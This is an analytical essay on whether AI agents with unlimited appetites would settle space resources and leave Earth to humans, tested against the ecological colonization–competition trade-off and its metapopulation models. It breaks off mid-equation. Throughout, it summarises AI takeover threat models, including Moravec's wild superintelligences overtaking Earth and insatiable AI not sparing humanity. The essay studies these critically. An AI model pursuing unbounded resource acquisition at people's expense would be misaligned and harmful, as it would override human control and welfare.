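# The colonization–competition trade-off and whether expansionist AI agents would move to unclaimed resources

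## The claim and the terms it uses

The colonization–competition trade-off is an idea from ecology about how a weak competitor survives. A species that loses every contest for a place to a stronger species can still persist because it reaches empty places sooner. It eventually loses each place it takes, but by then its offspring have reached others.

Several writers on artificial intelligence expect a similar division in the future, though they rarely put it in ecological terms. If some AI systems come to pursue their own growth without limit, these writers expect them to move to unclaimed resources, such as asteroids, sunlight that misses the Earth, and markets that do not exist yet. Humans, along with AI systems that want only a limited amount, would keep the Earth and the economy they already run. The two groups would not need shared values to coexist, because they would live in different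 places and have little reason to interfere with each other.

If the claim is right, an AI with an unlimited appetite is less of a threat to people than it sounds, and one sensible policy is to make travel to space as cheap as possible. If it is wrong, people may come to rely on a division of territory that nothing enforces.

### Trees and agents

When a storm or fire clears ground in a European wood, silver birch is often among the first trees to arrive. Each tree sheds huge numbers of tiny, winged seeds, some of which the wind carries a long way, and the seedlings grow fast in full light. Beech nuts are heavy and mostly fall near the parent, but each holds enough food to start a seedling in deep shade, so young beeches come up under the birches, outgrow them and eventually shade them out. Seed size explains both birch's early arrival and beech's later success, because a tree that produces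 many small seeds reaches more gaps but gives each seedling less food to help it compete.

The birch is the *colonizer* in this example and the beech is the *competitor*. Ecologists call each gap a *patch*, a place that one population can occupy. A region's patches, together with the species that live in them and the seeds that travel between them, make up a *metacommunity*. The birch eventually dies out in each patch, but it persists in the metacommunity as long as storms and fires keep opening new gaps.

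For AI, a patch might be a star system or a market, and agents occupy it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, whether a person, a company or an AI system running by itself. The function u(r) is the value an agent gets from holding r units of resources. A *bounded agent* has goals that a limited amount of resources will satisfy, so resources beyond that amount are worth little or nothing to it and its u flattens out. An *expansionist agent* always values having more, so its u keeps rising at every r.

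Bounded agents may be rarer than this suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, explain why in *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example of a satiable preference is oxygen. A diver with a broken tank will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles canisters at home. A preference for wealth, or for improving the world, is much harder to satisfy. An agent with both kinds of preference is insatiable overall, because one insatiable preference is enough. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and then defending it from anyone who might repaint it.

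That argument shows the direction of the agent's preference but not its strength. An illustrative agent might have the utility function u(r) = min(r, 1) + 0.001 × ln(1 + r). The first term stops growing once the agent has one unit, but the second keeps growing, so the agent is an expansionist by the definition above. Yet going from one unit to a billion raises its total utility only from about 1.00 to about 1.02. If it weighs risks by their average outcome, it would not accept a 3 percent chance of losing everything in exchange for that gain. Other expansionists would readily accept the same risk.

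The *frontier* is the resources that agents can reach but nobody yet holds or uses. It depends on technology as well as geography, so a star that no probe can reach is not yet on the frontier. *Settled places* are the territory, energy and markets that humans or bounded agents already hold. In a *partition*, each party keeps its own territory. The birch and the beech have no partition, because they coexist by continually succeeding each other on the same ground. That is much worse for whoever occupies a patch when its successor arrives.

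### Five premises

The argument for a partition between expansionist AI agents and everyone else needs five things to be true:

1. Most resources lie outside settled places.
2. An expansionist agent gains more per unit of effort at the frontier than in settled places.
3. Whatever makes an agent a fast colonizer of the frontier also makes it weaker in settled places.
4. The frontier stays open, so that an agent that wants more can always find more there.
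5. Settled agents keep what they hold.

The conclusion is that expansionist agents move to the frontier, that humans and bounded agents keep the settled Earth, and that this arrangement lasts.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are factual. We could in principle settle them without knowing what any AI wants, by adding up energy and matter, studying how machines for space differ from machines for Earth, and working out how fast the unclaimed part shrinks. Premise 4 also depends on law, since governments can close a frontier by claiming it. Premise 2 is only partly factual. Launch costs and solar power are measurable, but gain depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wants raw energy may do very well near the Sun, but one that wants human customers or influence over human governments won't find either in the asteroid belt.

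Premise 5 involves both sorts of question. Settled agents keep what they hold if they can defend it, which depends on relative strength, or if nobody strong enough to take it wants to, which depends on motive. The definition of an expansionist makes the second condition hard to rely on, because an agent that always values more resources also values the ones humans hold. Premises 1 and 2 cover where such an agent would go first, but not where it would stop.

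The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. In the wood, beech keeps its ground because birch cannot outcompete it there, and this explanation doesn't depend on motives. In the AI analogy, humans and modest AI systems correspond to the beech, the stronger competitor on its own ground. If they are not stronger there, premise 5 needs some other support, such as law, deterrence, or expansionists that happen to care about people.

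### Moravec's retirement plan

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out a detailed version of the story in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He expected that after about 2050 robots could replace people in every essential task. Since machines can work well in vacuum, production could move to the greater resources of the solar system, leaving the Earth to people as a nature preserve subsidized from space. The machines would take the rest of the universe.

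Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) describes a mechanism, based largely on taxation, that would push companies into space. In this scenario, fully automated companies do the work. Governments tax them to fund pensions and lower the retirement age in steps until it reaches birth, so the whole species enters what he called a "long, comfortable retirement". The taxes stay because robots never get the vote. By moving to space, companies can escape the heavy taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth and do the massive research needed to produce novelties that jaded human customers will still pay for. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid can process local material, grow into a laboratory of almost any size, and send its designs home.

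Moravec also proposed rules for the people and machines left behind. Companies would have built-in laws, including a duty to act together against any company that broke the law. Humans could become machines only by giving up their legal standing as humans, their subsidy, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. He called freely compounding superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth", but thought it could grow in space for a very long time before it noticeably affected the galaxy.

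In this version, voters send the expansionists away by making Earth more expensive than the frontier. Premise 2 is therefore partly a product of policy and holds only as long as the policy does. The same goes for premise 5. Humans keep the Earth because the companies' built-in laws bind them and police robots enforce the laws on the rest.

Moravec also described how a company's research division in space could end up free of its legal bindings by continuing to operate after the company fails. He called such divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*, which is included in Elon University's database of technology predictions. Their old laws rarely cover the situations they face, and they redesign themselves without supervision by human voters. Moravec called both these divisions and the ex-humans Exes.

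Moravec's *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) describes a retirement that ends badly for the retired. At the edge of expansion, the Exes compete in a "boundless land rush". Behind the edge, each is surrounded by neighbours and can grow only by using the matter it already holds more cleverly, or by encroaching on others through force, threats and persuasion. The more powerful mind almost always wins. Computation eventually becomes so much more valuable than physical activity that a wave of conversion into pure "cyberspace" spreads outward, overtakes the land rush and approaches the speed of light. Earth "can hardly escape the transformation". The conservative robots that guard it are helpless, and may go on as simulations defending a simulated planet.

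In Platt's blunter account of the interview, from another entry in the Elon University database, Moravec predicted that machines in space would develop at their own pace, outstrip those on Earth, and eventually be tempted to use the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" and was not especially upset about it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, which introduces his book *Robot*, he called the machines our progeny. He thought "tame" superintelligences might support us for a while, but that the future belongs to the "wild" ones.

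Anyone who cites Moravec for the partition has to deal with this ending, because it follows from his setup. He expected the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy" because it is less restricted and more competitive. Machines that succeed there become better at everything, including taking over others' territory, as if the birch had spread through every clearing in the region and returned able to grow in the shade. This is the opposite of premise 3, and without that premise, only rules protect the weaker party at home.

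Moravec also rejected premise 4. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he observed that as the machines expand, a shrinking fraction of their territory remains undeveloped, and success comes to depend on refining matter that somebody already holds. At a NASA workshop on the essay, he offered a scenario in which the machines strike a deal with humanity. The machines would get all the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and humans would get a synthetic world to live in. The session notes record plenty of resistance to his assumption that the machines would stay competitive. He attributed their competitiveness to their origins as products that companies had designed to dominate a market. Audience members wondered whether something practically immortal would keep an instinct for survival, or whether it might settle into artificial pleasure and ignore everyone.

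Finney (1997), in a mailing-list post titled *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summed up Moravec's scenario as "temporary stability", in which the AIs leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills mature. He contrasted it with the view of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected war much sooner. De Garis imagined one faction, the Cosmists, fleeing to space to build superintelligent machines, and another, the Terrans, chasing them with intent to destroy. The settled side starts that war, and none of the five premises rules this out. The argument therefore also has to assume that the people who stay at home are content to let the others go.

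### Sunlight, vacuum and a proposal

Later writers kept the departure but mostly dropped the ending. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, has made the prediction for years. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he forecast at a *Wired* event in 2016 that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would be in the asteroid belt by 2050, and that colonization of the galaxy would follow a few million years later. The headline conflates the two forecasts. He also said that humans would not play a big role in space and that he was fine with this.

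He gave the reason in a keynote to the AI for Good Global Summit, which TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reported. AIs, he said, will realize that most resources lie out in space and very few in our "thin film of biosphere", and that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. That figure is right. As an illustrative calculation, a disc with the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres, at 150 million kilometres from the Sun, catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Premise 1 is therefore very secure for energy. It is less obvious for other things that agents might want, such as customers, nearly all of whom are still on the Earth.

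The cosmologist Martin Rees argued for premise 2 on engineering grounds in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He wrote that the biosphere does not constrain advanced AI and is "far from optimal" for it, so interplanetary and interstellar space will be the preferred arena for robotic construction. But he drew no conclusion about safety, and in the same essay he raised the possibility that a machine with its own goals might treat humans as an encumbrance.

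Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, did draw the conclusion, more plainly than anyone else. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, argued that humans are suited only to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet while AIs have the entire universe to expand into, so there is no reason for violence between them. AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He compared the move to the human departure from the East African Rift Valley, and asked whether anyone wants to go back. The comparison weakens his case, because millions of people live in the Rift Valley, and in the early twentieth century British settlers, whose remote ancestors had left Africa, came back and took much of the Maasai's grazing land there. Tipler also expects the separation of humans and AIs to be temporary, but only because the Sun will one day engulf the Earth, and any humans still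 around will have to become software and follow the AIs out.

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, has made a proposal based on this prediction. His *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025) considers what a superintelligent AI would do with us, and Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes two of his ideas. One is to let a fairly smart AI modify its own utility function (the measure of what it values), so that it can turn itself into a "harmless stoner" that doesn't need to satisfy desires in the outside world. This would be a way to make expansionist agents bounded. The other is to change the AI's circumstances rather than its desires, by speeding up the development of outer space. Space is hostile to people but much less so to robots and computers, so people and AIs would have less to fight over.

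Smith's version is the most modest of these, and I think the easiest to defend.

He proposes to minimize competition over scarce resources, which would be useful even if some competition remained. A partition would go further, and cheaper access to space would not be enough to produce one.

### The premises that get little attention

These writers mostly discuss where the resources are and who can work there, and say very little about whether a good colonizer must be a weak competitor. Tipler comes closest to addressing this. He thought that AIs would be "born" as individuals with the non-violent attitude of science, since without it they could not adapt to the extreme environments of space. If that were true, AIs fit for the frontier would also be harmless at home, which is roughly what premise 3 requires. He cites Steven Pinker's finding that violence declines as technological civilization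 advances, and claims that science depends on free and peaceful exchange. This evidence is about human societies, so it gives only weak support to a conclusion about self-copying machines in the asteroid belt.

Moravec once drew a distinction that sounds like the ecological one. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he compares the robots at the outer edge of expansion to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers, who compete by having more interesting ideas than their neighbours. One group specializes in reaching new ground and the other in holding its own on crowded ground. But both groups are machines, with no humans in the comparison, and the interior robots, which are closest to the Earth, are the better thinkers.

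Only Moravec answers the question of whether the frontier stays open, and he says it does not. Schmidhuber's timescales imply that it stays open for a very long time. This is a weaker claim than premise 4, but it may be enough for anyone whose concern is the next few thousand years.

The usual argument that settled agents would keep what they hold is that the Earth is too small to be worth taking. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky describes this claim as common among "e/accs", people who want technology to accelerate. He rejects it because an agent may not give something up even when it would lose little by doing so. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber expected AIs to have many different goals, often in conflict with human ones, and thought that physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals help their owners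 multiply and become dominant. His view fits poorly with a lasting peace, since there is no obvious reason why such a contest would stop at the edge of the biosphere.

### Ecology in writing about AI

Work on the ecological model runs from J. G. Skellam in 1951 through Richard Levins and David Culver in 1971 and David Tilman in 1994 to recent papers such as *Species exclusion and coexistence in a noisy voter model* (2020). No published work seems to apply the model to AI agents, although the field puts out so many papers that one could easily exist. The work on AI agents that does draw on ecology uses other parts of it.

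*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) considers what happens if AI agents are driven by survival, and treats them and humans as two species competing in the same place for economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computing resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations over generations, with selection favouring the type of AI that grows fastest. Types are ranked on a scale where zero is a wholly self-directed AI. Under the model's assumptions, the AI population grows without limit. The human population does too if the favoured type ever rises above a certain threshold on the scale, because from then on human growth and the selection of such types reinforce each other. Coexistence in this model depends on which type of AI does well alongside humans, and the proof does not require either population to move away.

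*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes the closest thing to a division of territory, in an experiment with learning programs. In each round, only the best-performing agent learns. An agent that wins under one set of conditions comes to prefer those conditions. Two agents with identical strategies cannot both keep winning, so the agents come to specialize in different conditions, even without a bonus for doing so. Ecologists call the underlying principle competitive exclusion, which means that two species that live in exactly the same way cannot stably coexist.

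That is coexistence by niche, which differs from the colonization–competition trade-off. With niches, each party wins on its own ground. A beech outcompetes a birch on any ground the beech can reach, and the birch survives by arriving early. Rees and Tipler's point that machines suit the vacuum and people suit the air is a niche argument, though it may share something with the birch example. Both arguments need humans and bounded agents to be the stronger party at home, but Moravec expected robots to outdo people at every essential job on Earth before leaving it.

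## How a weaker competitor survives by arriving first

Skellam (1951), in *Random dispersal in theoretical populations*, worked out how much extra seed a plant needs to survive beside a rival that always beats it. He imagined a field divided into cells, each large enough for one plant, and two annual species that scatter their seeds over it at random. When seeds of both species land in the same cell, the stronger species takes it, perhaps because its seeds germinate earlier. The weaker species grows only in cells that the stronger one has missed. The stronger species always misses some cells, because random scattering drops several of its seeds in some cells and none in others.

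If the stronger species reaches a fraction X of the cells, the weaker one persists only if each of its plants makes more than X / [(1 − X) × ln(1/(1 − X))] times as many seeds as a plant of the stronger species. This threshold rises with X because fewer cells are left open and the weaker species needs more seeds to reach them. It is 1.44 when the stronger species reaches half the cells, 3.91 at 90 percent and 21.5 at 99 percent.

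In Skellam's next example, two plant species end up in separate habitats, the stronger in the rich one and the weaker in the poor one. Each stronger plant makes 400 seeds and each weaker plant makes 2,000. In the poor habitat, one seed in a thousand would grow up without competition. The stronger species therefore leaves an average of 0.4 successors per plant and dies out there even without a rival. The weaker species leaves two successors per plant and fills about 80 percent of the cells. In the rich habitat, where one seed in a hundred would grow up without competition, the stronger species fills 98 percent of the cells. The weaker species would need 12.7 times as much seed as its rival to survive there but has only five times as much, so it dies out.

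The two plants can occupy separate habitats without either showing restraint. The stronger species cannot sustain itself in the poor habitat, and the weaker one loses to it in the rich habitat. In the AI version, space would be the poor habitat and Earth the rich one, and people would have to be the stronger species.

Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, counted populations instead of plants. In their model, populations send migrants to other patches and sometimes die out. At equilibrium, these two processes leave some patches empty for a second species to colonize, even if the first species has no competitors and every patch suits it equally well.

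Some rare predatory ants in Colorado shared microhabitats less than expected, as if they were competing, even though such rare species should hardly ever meet. A simple model shows how these few meetings could still matter. If each of two species would hold 1 percent of patches by itself, its colonization rate exceeds its local extinction rate by only about 1 percent. If the first species doubles the second's extinction rate wherever they meet, which is in 1 percent of the second's patches, the second's average extinction rate rises by about 1 percent. That is enough to eliminate it from the whole region.

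Alan Hastings, in *Disturbance, coexistence, history, and competition for space* (1980), used a strict ranking in which the better competitor always wins, which Levins and Culver had not assumed. His model has a single rate of disturbance that empties every species' patches alike. *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (Tilman, 1994) showed that any number of species can coexist in such a model. Miller, Clenet and colleagues call it the Hastings–Tilman model in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off* (2024). The mathematics is not specific to plants, and Miller and colleagues note that Robert May and Martin Nowak reached the same equations independently while studying disease, where the patches are hosts and the species are parasites.

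### The two-species model

Let p₁ be the fraction of patches that the competitor holds and p₂ the fraction that the colonizer holds. Their shares change over time as follows:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The colonization rate c₁ is the number of patches that one competitor patch would colonize per year if every other patch were open to it, and c₂ is the same rate for the colonizer. In the competitor's equation, c₁p₁ is the rate at which its colonists arrive, and 1 − p₁ is the fraction of patches it can take, which includes every patch it does not already hold, even the colonizer's. It loses patches at the rate mp₁, where the turnover m is the rate at which occupied patches become empty.

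The colonizer can take only empty patches, a fraction 1 − p₁ − p₂ of the total. Like the competitor, it loses patches to turnover, at rate mp₂. It also loses patches at rate c₁p₁p₂ when competitors arrive and displace it. The colonizer has no effect on the competitor, so p₂ does not appear in the competitor's equation.

For AI, the displacement term would represent humans and bounded agents following the expansionists into space and taking over what they had built there. Predictions of a partition include no such takeover, and in them the colonizers leave and keep what they find.

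The competitor's share stops changing when its gains equal its losses, which means c₁(1 − p₁) = m. Its equilibrium is therefore

p₁ = 1 − m/c₁

and it survives as long as c₁ is greater than m.

To find out whether the colonizer can persist, suppose that it holds very few patches while the competitor is at equilibrium. The fraction of empty patches is then almost exactly m/c₁, so each colonizer patch founds new ones at the rate c₂m/c₁. It falls to turnover or displacement at the rate m + c₁p₁, and substituting the value of p₁ turns this into m + c₁ − m, or simply c₁. The colonizer spreads if c₂m/c₁ is greater than c₁, which gives the condition

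c₂ > c₁²/m

Miller and colleagues derive the same condition from the colonizer's equilibrium share, p₂ = 1 − m/c₂ − (1 + c₁/c₂)p₁.

Dividing both sides by c₁ shows that the colonizer has to be more than c₁/m times as fast as the competitor. Here c₁/m is the number of patches that one competitor patch would colonize before it becomes empty, if the rest of the region were open. The more successful the competitor is, the bigger the lead the colonizer needs, as in Skellam's field.

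### Why the colonizer needs turnover

Suppose m = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8. To persist, the colonizer needs a colonization rate above 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, and its rate is twice that. The competitor holds 50 percent of patches, the colonizer holds 25 percent, and 25 percent are empty. Without the competitor, the colonizer would hold 87.5 percent. The competitor keeps a patch for ten years on average, while the colonizer keeps one for only five because it loses as many patches to displacement as to turnover.

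If turnover falls to 0.02, patches empty a fifth as often and the competitor's share rises to 90 percent. The colonizer would need a colonization rate above 0.2²/0.02 = 2 to survive, and it dies out because its rate is lower. The table gives illustrative shares for the same two species at other turnover rates.

| Turnover (m) | Competitor | Colonizer | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
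| 0.05 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two species coexist only when turnover is between 0.05 and 0.20. Above that range, the competitor cannot replace its losses. Below it, the colonizer runs out of empty patches.

A calmer region is worse for the colonizer, even though its patches fall empty less often. When turnover falls, the competitor spreads just enough for the extra displacement to cancel that benefit, so colonizer patches still disappear at the rate c₁. Lower turnover therefore leaves the colonizer fewer empty patches to settle without making its own patches last any longer. If turnover stopped altogether, the competitor would eventually fill every patch, and no colonizer could be fast enough to survive.

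The textbook chapter *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* explains that species coexist in this model because all individuals die, so every species has to colonize new space. It is unclear what would play the role of death among AI agents. A self-repairing factory on an asteroid might hold its site for as long as the asteroid lasts, in which case the site would never reopen for colonization. A growing supply of new sites could substitute for sites reopening, but only while the supply kept growing.

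A head start makes no lasting difference in this model. Miller and colleagues prove that the shares settle at the same equilibrium from any starting point at which every species is present. If the colonizer in the example had the region to itself for a thousand years, the competitor would still end up with half the patches after it arrived. The colonizer survives by reaching each new gap early, rather than by having reached the region first. This reasoning doesn't hold under pre-emption, where an occupant keeps its patch until the patch falls empty.

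### If the faster species also wins contests

Suppose now that the species with the colonization rate of 0.8 also wins every local contest. With turnover at 0.1, it holds 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 87.5 percent of patches. To persist beside it, a weaker competitor would need a rate above 0.8²/0.1 = 6.4, which is eight times the stronger species' rate. The other species in the example has a rate of only 0.2, so it cannot persist.

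A species that is both slower and weaker always dies out. The threshold c₁²/m equals c₁ multiplied by c₁/m, and c₁/m is greater than one for any species that can survive by itself. The threshold is therefore always higher than the winner's own rate, c₁, so a slower species can't reach it.

In this illustrative case it also dies out quickly. Once the stronger species has reached its equilibrium, the slower one founds new patches at a rate of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 per patch per year and loses them at 0.8, so its share halves in less than a year. It cannot persist in a region that it once shared with a weaker colonizer, holding half the patches.

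Moravec described this situation, in which machines spread faster than people and also do everything better. If both are true, the ecological model predicts that the slower party will disappear wherever the two compete for the same patches, so it doesn't support a partition. The prediction assumes that the faster party keeps sending colonists everywhere, as a plant does. An AI agent could choose to stay away, but the reason would be its motives rather than the trade-off.

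Skellam's pair of habitats suggests that a weaker competitor can also survive by living where the stronger one cannot. His stronger plant could not replace itself in the poor habitat at all, whereas Rees says only that the biosphere is "far from optimal" for advanced AI. Computers already run on Earth in enormous numbers, and a place that is far from optimal for machines can still be well worth having.

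### Many species and the niche shadow

Tilman's version ranks any number of species from the strongest competitor to the weakest, and each species can displace all those below it. If the trade-off is strict, each species has a higher colonization rate than the one above it.

Every surviving species excludes some weaker competitors. In the two-species example, the stronger competitor has a colonization rate of 0.2 and the next species needs a rate above 0.4 to survive, so any weaker competitor with a rate between 0.2 and 0.4 dies out. Ecologists call this interval the stronger competitor's *niche shadow*. It is an example of *limiting similarity*, the principle that species must differ by some minimum amount to coexist.

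A simple rule gives the threshold at each step down the ranking:

new threshold = (rate of the species just added)² / old threshold

The threshold starts at m, because even the best competitor has to colonize patches faster than its patches become empty. Each species that survives raises the threshold. Species that fall inside a shadow die out without changing it.

A species casts a short shadow if it barely exceeds its own threshold. Suppose the second species has a threshold of 0.4 and a colonization rate of 0.8. The threshold for a third species is then 0.8²/0.4 = 1.6, so the shadow runs from 0.8 to 1.6. If the second species' rate is 0.5 instead, the shadow runs only from 0.5 to 0.625. At that rate it holds just 10 percent of patches, because even when it is rare it founds new patches only 25 percent faster than it loses them to turnover and displacement. It therefore has little effect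 on weaker competitors.

Because shadows can shrink in this way, any number of species can fit along the trade-off. Kinzig, Levin and colleagues (1999) found this suspicious. With many species, neighbours in the ranking can become almost identical and recovery from a disturbance extremely slow. They concluded that the model may need more realistic rules for how far and how fast one species excludes another. The two-species example shows the same slowness, since a colonizer with a rate of 0.41, just above the threshold of 0.4, would take about 140 years to double its share from a small start.

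Tight packing also requires precise spacing between the rates, and small changes would eliminate many species. Miller and colleagues therefore took a pool of species with random traits and worked out how many would survive competition in the long run.

They drew each species' colonization rate independently from the same probability distribution, then ranked the species from the slowest, which was the best competitor, to the fastest, which was the worst. They found the survivors by going down the ranking and applying the threshold rule at each step, which avoids simulating the dynamics. They repeated this for 100,000 random pools at each pool size, from two species to more than a thousand.

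They tested four main distributions. The uniform distribution spreads rates evenly over a range, and the triangular one has few slow species and many fast ones. Both have a maximum rate, while the exponential and Pareto distributions have no maximum and include a few species far faster than the rest. In all four cases, about half the species survived, and the fraction did not fall as the pool grew.

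This happens because the threshold rule is nearly symmetric. In a large pool, a surviving species usually clears its threshold by a small margin, and its shadow extends about the same distance above the species. The gap to the next species in the pool is random, with the same typical size, so the next species is about as likely to fall inside the shadow as beyond it.

The best competitor always survives, and the number of other survivors is distributed as if each remaining species had an independent 50 percent chance. For an illustrative pool of 64 species, this gives an average of 32.5 survivors in total, and between 25 and 40 about 95 percent of the time. The probability that all 64 survive is about one in nine quintillion. The survivors' rates are more evenly spaced than those of a randomly chosen half of the pool, because competition removes species whose rates are too close to a stronger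 competitor's.

The figure of one half depends on the slowest species in the pool having rates close to m. If turnover is much lower than those rates, the best competitors fill most of the patches and exclude a wide range of weaker ones. If it is much higher, many species cannot replace their losses even without competition. Diversity is greatest at intermediate turnover, as in the two-species table. De Laender (2023), in *Assembly in metacommunities driven by a competition-colonization tradeoff*, welcomed the result but warned against extrapolating it beyond this model. He was particularly interested in models where the order of arrival affects which species survive.

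If there are many kinds of AI agent, the random pool may be a better comparison than the birch and the beech. It is less reassuring for people, because only the top competitor is certain to survive. Even with a perfectly strict trade-off, the others have only about an even chance. With the triangular distribution, the second-best competitor in a large pool has about a one in four chance, because there are few slow species and the gaps between them are wide.

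Even the top competitor can die out if a stronger one arrives. In the illustrative example, suppose that a newcomer beats the old competitor in every contest but colonizes more slowly, at a rate of 0.15. To survive alongside the newcomer, the next species must colonize at a rate above 0.15²/0.1 = 0.225. The old competitor's rate of 0.2 is below that threshold, so it dies out even though it colonizes faster than the newcomer.

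Miller and colleagues also studied communities in which new species keep appearing. If newcomers come from a fixed pool and can try again after failing, the community ends up with the same survivors as before. If every newcomer is a new species with a single chance, diversity grows much more slowly. Once the community is large, about half the newcomers establish themselves, but many of them drive out species already there. The average number of species after τ attempts is at least ln(τ/2 + 1), which is about 5 after 300 attempts and 13 after a million. Simulated numbers were well above this minimum but grew at the same slow pace in the long run. AI developers keep producing new kinds of agent, so the case where every newcomer is new probably fits AI agents better than the fixed pool does.

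All these results assume an unlimited number of patches. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, regard unlimited coexistence as an artifact of the model's assumptions, which include a perfect ranking, constant rates and instant takeover. They simulated a finite landscape of 160,000 sites, using a variant in which all species colonize equally fast but stronger competitors die sooner. About 45 species persisted when offspring could land anywhere, about 100 when they could reach only nearby sites, and about 120 when they could reach only the four adjacent sites. Short-range dispersal isolates species, so a weak competitor can last longer before a strong one reaches it.

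Distance might protect weaker parties in space in the same way, once they had spread to many places. A species with many patches can lose some and recolonize from the others, and an equilibrium share of 50 percent describes the average result. But on the scale of planets, humans hold only one patch, so if they lost it, they would have nowhere to recolonize from.

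## Where the ecological result fails, in theory and in experiments

In the two-species model, a colonist of the stronger species takes any patch it reaches, even if the weaker species already lives there. Some organisms seem to compete this way. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) cites ascidians (sea squirts) on rocky shores and the grassland plants that Tilman studied. Among those plants, the stronger species seem to displace their neighbours because they need less from the soil. A trade-off with colonization is plausible for them, because a plant that puts more energy into roots has less for seeds.

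Trees are harder to displace. A beech that comes up under a birch can overtop it after some decades, but a seed that lands under a full-grown beech usually can't take its place until that tree dies. This advantage of the established tree, called pre-emption, changes which species survives.

### When occupants cannot be displaced

Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, modeled plants whose adults can't be displaced by newcomers, just as a seed can't displace a grown tree. Adults die for unrelated reasons, and young plants then compete for each gap in a lottery. They found that under these rules, a trade-off between competition and colonization cannot produce coexistence by itself.

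A lottery example shows why. Suppose each plant of one species makes 100 strong seeds, each worth five tickets in the draw for a gap, and each plant of another species makes 400 weak seeds, each worth one ticket. The strong-seeded species has 500 tickets per plant and the weak-seeded species has 400, so every year the strong-seeded species wins a larger share of the gaps than its share of the plants, until the other species is gone. If the weak-seeded species made 600 seeds per plant, it would win instead. The outcome depends only on the number of seeds per plant multiplied by the tickets per seed, and the species with the higher total eventually takes every gap. Becoming rare doesn't help the losing species, because each of its plants still has fewer tickets.

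Skellam's annual plants could coexist without displacing living adults because one strong seed beat any number of weak ones, rather than entering a lottery with them. Strong seeds missed some cells, and the weaker species could live in those.

Pre-emption can also eliminate a species that never loses a patch to a competitor. In a hypothetical example, a fast colonizer has a colonization rate of 0.8 and a slow holder has a rate of 0.2. Each loses 1 percent of its patches a year, and neither can take a patch from the other. The colonizer spreads until its gains equal its losses, when 0.01/0.8 = 1.25 percent of all patches are vacant. The holder then adds 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 percent to its patches each year but loses 1 percent, so it shrinks by 0.75 percent a year and halves about every 92 years. After a little over 900 years, it has about a thousandth of the patches it started with.

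The colonizer took only empty patches and never attacked the holder. A rule against seizing territory would therefore not be enough to protect humans and bounded agents if their patches sometimes fell vacant. Companies fail, leases expire and owners sell, and a faster rival could fill most of the openings. Settled agents could then lose what they hold even if nobody seized it, contrary to premise 5.

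The holder's own loss rate matters most here. If it lost only 0.2 percent of its patches a year, it would keep spreading until vacancies fell to 1 percent, and the colonizer, which needs 1.25 percent to sustain itself, would slowly die out. At a loss rate of exactly 0.25 percent, neither would have an advantage. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* reports that, in general, one species survives under strict pre-emption unless the rates balance exactly.

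Under pre-emption, holders that never lose a patch persist whatever the colonizer does. They may even win in the end, because they keep every vacant patch they fill, while the colonizer's patches keep becoming vacant.

Yu and Wilson also found that variation in the spacing of patches can restore coexistence. Species that make many seeds can do best where patches are close together, and species whose seeds travel far can do best where patches are far apart. The location of habitat loss then matters as well as the amount, because clearing only the areas where patches are far apart would remove the habitat that suits the species whose seeds travel far.

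This comes closer to a partition than the original model does. Star systems are much farther apart than markets on Earth, so agents that specialized in long journeys might do best in space, while agents that multiplied quickly did best at home. But the trade-off is now between two ways of colonizing, and an agent that was good at both would win in both regions. The partition would also require humans and bounded agents to be the ones that multiplied quickly at home, and most people would not describe them that way.

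### When some takeovers succeed

Most real cases probably lie between complete displacement and complete pre-emption. An occupant may be hard but not impossible to remove. Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2006), in *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, added this possibility to the model and found, to their surprise, that some pre-emption can make coexistence more likely.

Adler (2006), in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)*, gives a general equation for the model, and the two-species conditions follow from it. Let s be the fraction of the competitor's arrivals at colonizer patches that end in a takeover, so that s = 1 means displacement and s = 0 means pre-emption. With equal turnover for both species, the colonizer can spread from a small start if

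c₂ > c₁ + s × c₁(c₁ − m)/m

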